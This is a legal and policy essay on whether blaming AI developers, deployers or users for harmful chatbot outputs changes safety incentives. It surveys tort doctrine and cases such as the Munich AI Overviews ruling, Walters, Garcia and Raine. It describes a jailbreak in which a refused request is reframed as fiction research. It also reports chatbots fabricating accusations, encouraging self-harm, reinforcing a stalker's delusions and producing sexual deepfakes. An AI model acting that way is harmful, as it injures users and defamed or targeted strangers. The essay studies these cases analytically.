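# Whether blaming the AI model or its developer for harmful outputs changes safety incentives

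## Who can be held responsible for what an AI system does

Lawyers, philosophers and economists all ask which person or company must answer for the harm when an AI system hurts someone. The question has become a practical one within a few years. Families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of relatives, and people have sued over false accusations in AI-written text. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into the networks of outside organisations. The hacking was one of the harms that prompted *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors divide the fault. The law on all of this remains unsettled.

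Victims need to know who can be held responsible for an AI system's actions so that they know whom to sue. The answer may also affect safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economic analysis of accident law, links investment in prevention to who bears the loss, and warns that a party with no risk of bearing it will tend to invest too little. If that is right, how a court or the public assigns responsibility after one accident could change how carefully a company builds its next model.

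### The parties

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or actions. An AI system is the model together with the software around it, such as a chat window or a set of tools. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer offers a product or service built on the model, and may be the same company. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a separate deployer, Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. The user is the person or organisation that gives the system its instructions. The victim is the person harmed, who may be the user or someone with no connection to the system.

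Definitions of these terms vary. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in the sense above.

Knowledge of an AI system's risks is spread unevenly along its supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they will do with a system but may not know about failures that someone earlier in the chain has already found. There may be several deployers between the developer and the user, and no single company controls the whole chain.

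Under current tort doctrine, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot compensate anyone. Although some people blame the system itself, every legal claim has to be against a human being or a company.

The party people blame may not be the one that can pay, which is one reason to distinguish attribution, blame and liability. Attribution is the judgement that an output or action counts as a particular party's doing. Blame is the moral judgement that a party is at fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, or to obey a court order because of it. A company can face either blame or liability without the other.

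Suppose a developer trains a language model and a deployer runs a companionship app on it. A user in great distress asks the chatbot for advice on doing something dangerous. The chatbot refuses and offers a helpline number. The user asks again, this time presenting the request as research for a short story, and the chatbot answers. He follows the advice and suffers an injury that costs him $100,000. Engineers call his second request a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a system's safeguards. The user is also the victim, which matters a good deal when assigning responsibility.

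### The legal terms

Most private claims of this kind fall under tort law, the rules that let an injured person sue over a wrongful or injurious act. The usual tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who looks at a phone and hits someone is negligent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing must normally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The duty does not depend on a contract. Lawfare notes that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers.

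Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for a court to count it. Closeness usually depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a house painter who has a mishap with a bucket above a parked car. He could not reasonably foresee that the car's owner would have a heart attack over it, so he is probably not liable for the heart attack.

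Foreseeability is hard to apply to chatbots because a developer cannot predict which harmful sentence a model will produce in reply to which prompt. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that some scholars think it is enough to foresee the general type of failure. Yao accepts that this supports finding that the developer owed some duty of care, but doubts that it helps a court divide fault among several parties. In the running example, the general type is easy to foresee because users have reworded refused requests since chatbots began refusing them.

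Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, where the neighbour pays even after taking reasonable precautions. Claims over defective products are another branch of strict liability. Vicarious liability makes one party responsible for wrongs committed by another acting on its behalf. An employer may have to pay if an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, but ordinarily not if the employee was acting outside the job.

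The remaining terms concern how a court divides damages. Suppose a jury finds the user in the example 30 percent at fault, the developer 60 percent and the deployer 10 percent. Under comparative fault, the court deducts the user's share, and he recovers $70,000 of his $100,000 in damages. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, he recovers nothing if he was at fault at all. Some American states bar recovery once the user's share reaches 50 percent, so raising it from 49 to 50 percent cuts what the companies owe from $51,000 to zero.

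Where liability is several, each company owes only its own share, here $60,000 for the developer and $10,000 for the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the user loses that $10,000. Where liability is joint and several, the user can collect the full $70,000 from either company, so the developer may have to pay a bankrupt deployer's share. This gives a wealthy developer reason to care about small percentages of fault and about its customers' solvency.

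### Four views of one reply

Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that modern AI models can function as speakers, tools and agents. People describe the same harm differently depending on which role they have in mind.

On the own-speech view, the chatbot's reply is the company's own statement. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*, an essay of June 2026, argues that a company answers for inaccuracies in what its hired writers produce, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice answers for malpractice, so a company should not escape liability by giving the job to software. In the example, this view applies first to the deployer, whose name is on the app. The user would have to prove that the reply counts as the deployer's words and that the same words from a human employee would have been wrongful. The fact that he coaxed out the reply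 is a weaker defence than it may seem, because a human counsellor who gave the same answer to the same story would probably still be at fault. The view also has a drawback for plaintiffs, because AI companies defending chatbot lawsuits have argued that the outputs are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, as the Korean reporter 정 (2026) notes in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, citing *New York Times* coverage.

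The defective-product view treats the reply as the result of a flaw in something the company made and supplied. It places responsibility on the developer, though Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that an injured person can usually claim against anyone in the supply chain. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant sells such products commercially, that this one was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. American law recognises defects of design, manufacture and warning. Here the most obvious defect is one of design, because the model stops refusing as soon as the user mentions a short story. One difficulty is that software resembles both a product and a service, and courts usually ask whether the provider of a harmful service took reasonable care instead of applying strict liability. Another is that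 courts often judge a design against the alternatives available at the time, which again raises the question of reasonable care. The plaintiff has a harder case if every chatbot on the market would have yielded to the same trick.

The misuse view holds the user responsible for the output because he turned a tool to a harmful end. The company would try to show that its safeguard worked, that the user deliberately defeated it, and that his act was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so independent that it replaces the earlier one as the legal cause. *Operational Agency* (2026), discussing copyright, contrasts a naive user with a sophisticated one whose malicious prompt may well be a superseding cause, and adds that even then a developer who negligently built a tool so easy to exploit may share liability. The distressed user fits neither description. He knew he was getting round a refusal,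 but he had no malice towards anyone and was in no state to weigh the risk. Since he is also the victim, a court that fully accepted the misuse view would leave the loss with him. If he had used the advice to hurt someone else, there would at least be someone to sue under that view, though he might be unable to pay.

The autonomous-agent view treats the reply as the conduct of the AI system itself. This fits a single answer to a single question poorly. It is more plausible for a scenario that Yao draws from litigation, in which a companion chatbot shifts over many conversations towards encouraging self-harm without anyone having told it to. Because the system cannot be a defendant, the view can be used to argue either for or against the company's liability. The company may try to avoid all liability by arguing that it neither directed nor could have foreseen what the system did. A plaintiff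 may try to hold the company vicariously liable for all of the harm by proving that the system caused it while doing the job the company gave it, as an employee would.

Lawyers can plead several of these views at once, and Yao objects to choosing between "the user's tool" and "the company's product" because tort law has long divided fault among many parties. The views still matter when a verdict divides fault, because each makes different facts relevant: whose name was on the reply, how weak the refusal was, what the user intended, or what task the system had.

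### From attribution to safety decisions

Long before the conversation took place, the developer in the example could choose which precautions to take, meaning any measures that lower the chance or size of a harm. One was alignment work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment work here would mean training the model to recognise distress behind a fictional frame. Another precaution was testing, such as running thousands of simulated conversations with vulnerable users who reword their requests. The developer could also have delayed or limited the release, for instance by keeping the model out of companionship apps until it reliably refused such requests. These precautions take money and time, and the report notes that a company that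 delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

The most familiar way attribution could affect these choices is through damages. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Courts may also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish. These depend on whether the company knew of the danger and released the product anyway, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*. A test that exposes the short-story trick lets the developer fix it, but also creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer could use to show the developer knew. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

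Courts and regulators can restrict a model's release directly, rather than discouraging it through financial liability. 정 reports that in the autumn of 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside body had approved its safeguards. A judge who attributed the harm to users would have little basis for such an order.

Insurers and investors pass liability on through premiums, exclusions and the cost of capital, and may first ask for evidence of testing. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that findings about what went wrong are then kept secret so they can't be used as evidence of negligence.

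Blame can damage a developer's reputation and its ability to keep and hire staff without a court ruling. Even if the developer wins its case, customers can leave and researchers can resign or decline a job.

Companies can also undo some of what a court decides. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers and deployers are well placed to divide liability between themselves, by contract beforehand or in a settlement afterwards, so moving fault from one to the other may change little. Contracts can also shift losses to customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A stranger defamed by a chatbot has signed no contract, so it is harder for companies to bargain away a court's choice of whom to hold responsible.

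Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in October 2026 US senators of both parties argued that liability for the makers and users of advanced AI would give companies more incentive to prevent harm. A test of that claim would compare cases with the same model, reply and injury that differ only in whom courts, regulators or the public hold responsible. It would measure whether the developer spends more or less on alignment, tests differently, or waits longer before release.

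## Court rulings that treat outputs as the company's own words

In a judgment of 28 May 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries displayed with its search results, as Google's own words. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, the overview began with "Yes", followed by accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to make identification harder. The cited source was a law firm's warning about other companies and did not mention the publisher.

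Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement. The model had reworded and reordered the material and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence the algorithm. German law normally spares search engines from liability until someone tells them of an obvious violation, because an operator can't check the whole web and the internet would be unusable without search. The court refused to extend that protection to overviews because people can search without them and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on. The publisher also had nobody else to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusation.

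Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can follow the links. The judges compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The publisher had asked for an interim injunction, so damages were not at issue. The court barred Google from repeating most of the accusations, and each repetition can cost it up to €250,000. The overview had changed by the time of the hearing, but Google had not signed a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old text again. This kind of liability does not depend on fault, according to the original German text, LG München I (2026). Google announced an appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German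 Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result in a much smaller case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, but it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation,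 a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. One award of this size would not change how companies build chatbots, but claims from thousands of customers given the same wrong answer might.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China, by contrast, declined to treat a chatbot's promise as the company's own in a ruling reported in early 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university's campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The judges held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration, and that the company had not authorised the chatbot to make promises on its behalf. They assessed the wrong information under negligence law and found that the company had warned users about errors and used accepted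 techniques to reduce them.

The Hangzhou judges looked for an intention behind the promise, while the Munich judges looked at what the company had presented to the public. Both approaches are familiar from cases about human employees. A junior clerk who promises a customer a fortune probably does not bind the employer, but the employer may well have to pay if the clerk misstates the refund policy. The Hangzhou ruling is weaker evidence against treating outputs as the company's own words than it first appears, because it mostly concerns an absurd promise that no reasonable customer would have taken for company policy.

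### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle in American law that the German publisher did not face. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why social networks are not normally liable for their users' posts. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), a Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over material created entirely by another person. Relabelling the claims as negligence, defective design or failure to warn did not prevent dismissal, as shown by the passages reproduced in Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*.

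Section 230 covers only information from another provider, and it counts as a provider anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a model makes up a criminal conviction, the company cannot attribute it to another author. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its chatbots accused him of rape and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists three arguments from Google, about damages, publication and malice, and notes that the company assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

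Cases in which a model summarises or repeats what other people wrote are harder. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), argue that immunity will depend on the technical details of each system. A system that retrieves a web page and quotes it word for word has a better claim to protection than one that rewrites it. If courts draw the line there, they will reward developers for building systems that quote. That would prevent the kind of fabrication that occurred in Munich, but it would also let a company repeat someone else's libel verbatim, with no legal reason to check it.

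### Why Mark Walters lost

Even when Section 230 does not block a defamation claim, the plaintiff must prove that a false statement of fact reached at least one other person, damaged the plaintiff's reputation and involved some degree of fault. A private individual must normally show at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

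Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist researching a lawsuit that Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The judge at first let the case go ahead, and Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, warned companies that such fabrications might create liability. But OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025.

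Walters failed on almost every element. ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about its accuracy, and he soon worked out that the accusation was false, so the judge concluded that neither he nor a reasonable reader in his position would have taken it as fact. To show actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. According to Adams, the Georgia court found this insufficient because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. On negligence, the court accepted expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. It held that releasing a product known to make occasional mistakes is not careless in itself, since treating it that way would amount to strict liability. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

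A defamation case is very weak when the only reader did not believe the statement, whoever wrote it. Starbuck's suit against Google is a better test. He lists 22 false statements between August and October 2025, and says that he had already complained to Google on social media and in two letters to its legal department. Google took the misuse view in its reply, arguing that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

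Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google in July 2026. Her decision tells us little about whether he will win, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether success is possible. Some of his allegations come from the chatbot's outputs, including a statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on that statement. Adams deferred the issue until the parties have exchanged evidence.

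### A speaker's liability and a speaker's rights

In the United States, a company that speaks through its model can claim the constitutional protection given to speakers, including the actual malice rule, which the Supreme Court derived from the First Amendment in 1964. Treating outputs as the company's own speech therefore lets a defamed senator sue the company but makes the suit very hard to win. Some companies have sought broader protection, as Character Technologies did when it invoked the First Amendment against a lawsuit over its chatbot, brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. If courts accept such defences broadly, a regulator who wants to delay a model or change its outputs, as Florida's attorney general does, may have to meet the standards that apply to censorship.

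*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues for First Amendment protection of AI output. Developers make many expressive choices when they train a model, such as which views it should treat as respectable and how it should discuss a war. Users also have rights, because the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as giving it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to request it from the post office, although foreign governments have no First Amendment rights of their own. Liability could also chill speech, because a company that has to pay for every mistake about a living person may stop answering questions about living people, including those it would have answered correctly.

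Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody at the company chose the words, meant them or even knew of them. He argues that a developer who builds a system that can produce almost any statement has not said everything it produces. The judges in Munich reasoned similarly when they weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. They wrote that an algorithm-generated opinion does not express any person's conviction, and that Google's overviews were primarily a commercial activity. They therefore gave the statement less protection than a journalist's opinion would receive, while still attributing it to Google. These positions are consistent because a company can be answerable for words that express nobody's views.

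This reply answers the claim about developers' expression well, but it works less well against listeners' rights, which don't depend on anyone having meant the words. However, listeners have little interest in receiving false accusations, so their rights support access to accurate answers much more than they support immunity for defamation.

Salib's argument could still hurt American plaintiffs. Actual malice is a state of mind, and Adams explains that a plaintiff suing an institution must prove it in the particular people responsible for the publication. If nobody at Google meant the words or knew of them, it is hard to see who knew they were false. Starbuck tries to avoid this problem by alleging that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him. A plaintiff without such a theory must show that someone at the company learned of the falsehood and let it continue.

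### How fault rules affect the work on a model

The rules differ in which errors cost a developer money. A developer can reduce its model's errors in general, search for particular false statements, or filter out certain answers before they reach the user.

Liability without fault, as in the Munich ruling, gives the company a reason to prevent even errors it doesn't know about. The injunction covers only a list of accusations against one publishing group, so Google could comply most easily by filtering out those accusations. The prospect of similar suits gives it a broader incentive. Following the judges' reasoning, Google could automatically compare each overview with its sources and remove whatever they do not support, which would protect every business that people search for by name.

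A negligence standard rewards care that a company can prove in court. OpenAI benefited from an expert who could describe its efforts to reduce errors, so other developers have a reason to make similar efforts and keep records of them. But once a company has done what a court considers reasonable, further improvement brings no legal advantage.

The actual malice standard gives developers the least encouragement to test their models. *Walters* suggests that a developer can measure its overall error rate fairly safely, since general knowledge of errors does not prove knowledge of a particular one. Testing the model with questions about named politicians is riskier because the results can be used to prove what the company knew, as with punitive damages. Avoiding such tests on purpose is also risky, since the Supreme Court has accepted deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice,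 but a company that never thought to run them is probably safe.

Adding a disclaimer takes less work than any of this. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January that its overviews could not have defamed a man because their disclaimers meant that ordinary users would not take them as fact. If one fixed sentence at the bottom of the screen defeats every claim, the company has no legal incentive to be accurate. Adams declined to go that far without evidence of which warning Google had shown to whom. A warning shown only on doubtful answers requires the developer to find out when its model is likely to be wrong, which is real safety work. A court could encourage that work by giving weight to specific warnings and very little to universal ones.

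A company can no longer plead ignorance of an error once it has been notified. In the Munich case, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. According to the publisher, a similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. In another American suit, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that Google's overviews kept calling him a convicted murderer long after he complained. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he then added newer examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

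A rule based on notice encourages companies to answer complaints quickly. It doesn't help people who never learn what a chatbot tells strangers about them in private conversations, and they may well be the majority. It can also encourage a company to make complaining difficult, unless courts count an ignored email as notice. It is also unclear whether a company must carry a correction over to its next model. Starbuck first complained in 2023 about Bard, which Google later merged into Gemini, and Adams was willing to consider that the two might share a defect. If other judges agree, developers will have a reason to keep a list of known falsehoods and test each new model against it.

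A developer can easily block a topic, but correcting one factual error in a model is difficult because the developer cannot look up the false sentence and delete it. In an example with invented figures, the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about people's criminal records expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages for false answers. Spending $30,000 a year on accuracy would reduce those damages to $5,000. The table gives the developer's annual result when the topic earns a little and when it earns more.

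| Choice | Topic earns $10,000 | Topic earns $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | −$40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Improve accuracy | −$25,000 | +$5,000 |
| Block the topic | $0 | $0 |

The developer improves accuracy only if the topic earns more than $35,000, the cost of the work plus the damages that remain. Otherwise it blocks the topic, even if the answers are worth a great deal to tenants, employers or journalists who pay nothing extra for them. If a strict fault standard or an effective disclaimer cut the expected damages from $50,000 to $5,000, the developer would leave the model alone in both cases. Liability therefore leads the developer to improve accuracy only if the expected damages are high enough, and the answers profitable enough, to justify the work. Many questions about obscure people will not be profitable enough.

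A settlement can be cheaper still. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to a *Verge* article that techyes reposted. The settlement may have improved the chatbot's answers about Starbuck, and perhaps about people who share his politics, but it gave Meta no particular reason to prevent false claims about other people.

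Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley urge courts to consider which technical designs their rulings will encourage, and ChatGPT's name filter shows why. *Ars Technica* reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The filter stopped the false claim, but it also kept ChatGPT from saying anything true about him or about anyone else called Brian Hood.

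## Lawsuits over defective design and user misuse

Families who sue a chatbot company over a suicide mostly claim that it supplied a defective product. They rarely argue about whose words the chatbot's replies were. The company can answer that the user misused the product, and both sides then rely on the same facts. If a teenager got around a safeguard, his parents will say it was badly designed, while the company will say he misused the product.

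### Defect and misuse in the short-story example

A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. American courts use two main tests. A product is defective under the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In many states the plaintiff must also propose a reasonable alternative design, a change that was practical at the time and would have prevented or reduced the harm.

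An alternative design could address the case of the distressed user who presented a refused request as research for a short story. Once a user has asked for dangerous advice for himself, the model would keep refusing practical details for the rest of the conversation, whatever reason he gives. Suppose that 50 users a year suffer injuries of this kind, at $100,000 each, and that the change would prevent 40 of these injuries and cost the developer $1 million a year. That would avoid $4 million in harm, for a net benefit of $3 million, but it would also turn away some real novelists. If the answers they lose are worth more than $3 million, the change does more harm than good, and a court that weighs risks against benefits should not call the existing design defective.

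A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. This claim does little for the user in the example, because the chatbot's first refusal had already warned him. A warning to the deployer, the companionship company, might have mattered more. If the developer had told it that users could get around the model's refusals by framing requests as fiction, it could have added its own filter.

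Foreseeable misuse is incorrect use that a company can reasonably expect and must account for when designing a product. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. Misuse that the company could not have expected may defeat a design-defect claim, while foreseeable misuse usually just increases the user's share of the fault.

Whether the user's act was a superseding cause depends on much the same question. The act does not relieve the company of liability if the risk of that act is what made the design careless. The second request in the example was easy to foresee, so it would probably reduce the user's damages, for example by the 30 percent assumed earlier, without ending his claim. The developer would have a much better defence against someone who spent a week extracting the same advice through a hundred innocent-looking questions from several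 accounts.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, as well as the company's two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove.

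Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and earlier judges had rejected product claims over the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) followed a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A man hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the company's app distracted the driver, and that ruling treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not the ideas it conveyed.

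Garcia complained about the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge allowed the product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, so the First Amendment defence did not end the case.

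Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that the line between design and expression is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the app's human mannerisms, which consist largely of words. His argument is weaker for a missing age check, which a lawyer can describe without quoting any conversation. Goldman adds that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks that the government may not constitutionally require. But a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks on sexual websites, so this second argument is now weaker for sexual material.

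The distinction affects which safety work the ruling encourages. A company that follows the ruling closely has good reason to add age checks, reporting buttons and content filters, but less reason to improve the model's own judgement. In the running example, the defect lies in how the developer trained the model to refuse, but it shows only in the words of a reply, so a judge could classify it either way.

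The defendants also argued that they owed the boy no duty of care. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide usually depends on having custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. The judge relied instead on the more general rule that a defendant who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Releasing the app was enough to create such a risk, given the allegation that the defendants knew its dangers.

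Google had not sold the app, so Garcia sued it as a component supplier. Such a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped build the component into a product and thereby made the product defective. The judge said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, along with computing services without which the app could not have existed.

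Goldman fears that any developer who lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build, and that developers would respond by offering only their own products. The judge's reasoning about Google's part in building the app is narrower, because Google's alleged involvement was unusually deep. But a supplier can be liable without such involvement if its component is itself defective, and the developer in the running example supplied the component that failed. If courts applied that rule widely, a developer would have to care about its model's refusals in every app that used it. It might also refuse to supply small deployers who could not share the cost of a claim.

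Garcia also claimed that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies supply a defective product. Carelessness was not enough for this claim, so she needed evidence of actual knowledge, which she found in reports by Google's own employees about the dangers of the company's language models. In this case, safety research made it easier to sue. A supplier that had never studied the risk would have been safer from this claim, though not from strict product liability.

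The case never reached a jury. The parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026 and the court closed the case, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) in a later dispute over lawyers' fees. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle several families' suits on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability in the filings. The May 2025 ruling therefore shows that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that they can win, and other courts need not follow it.

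### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI blamed user misuse in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Raine and Raine's *Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims give the parents a fallback if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service and not a product subject to strict liability.

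In response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the injuries to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent and prohibit anyone from bypassing safeguards or using it for self-harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers said that the chatbot had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act (Carrier Management, 2025).

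OpenAI can hardly call self-harm an unforeseeable use of its product when its terms of use prohibit it by name. The terms may still support an argument that the user was partly at fault, but that argument is weak against a 16-year-old in distress, and it does not answer the claim that a better design would have protected him.

The hundred referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence because they show that a safeguard operated many times. They also show that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and continued the conversation. The parents could propose a design that ends such a conversation, brings in a human reviewer or alerts a parent after repeated warnings. They would then have to prove that this design would probably have saved their son, which is hard when a determined user can open another account or switch to another chatbot.

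The Raines' suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm methods, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Murphy's order determined where the cases would proceed and left the misuse defence to be decided later.

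Coordination increases OpenAI's potential losses. The plaintiffs can share evidence about how the company designed and tested GPT-4o, the model in many of these suits. A finding against that design in one case would encourage settlements in the others. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

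### When the victim is not the user

The misuse view is harsher on a stranger than on a user, because the stranger never accepted any terms and did nothing wrong. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of GPT-4o. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegations that the chatbot encouraged his delusions about her and helped him write false clinical-style reports, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The man is the obvious wrongdoer, but OpenAI could easily stop his use of ChatGPT. A court can attribute most of the harm to the user and still hold the company responsible for not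 cutting him off once it knew of the misuse.

Victims of deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI, may also be unable to find the users who requested them. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*, a woman alleges that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only xAI, not the users, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. The case was at an early stage in February 2026.

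Her design claim is stronger in one respect than the claim in the running example, because a person who asks a chatbot to undress a real woman has not disguised the request. The alternative design is to refuse such requests, which would take little away from legitimate users. If xAI could defeat the suit by blaming anonymous users, it would have little financial reason to build that refusal.

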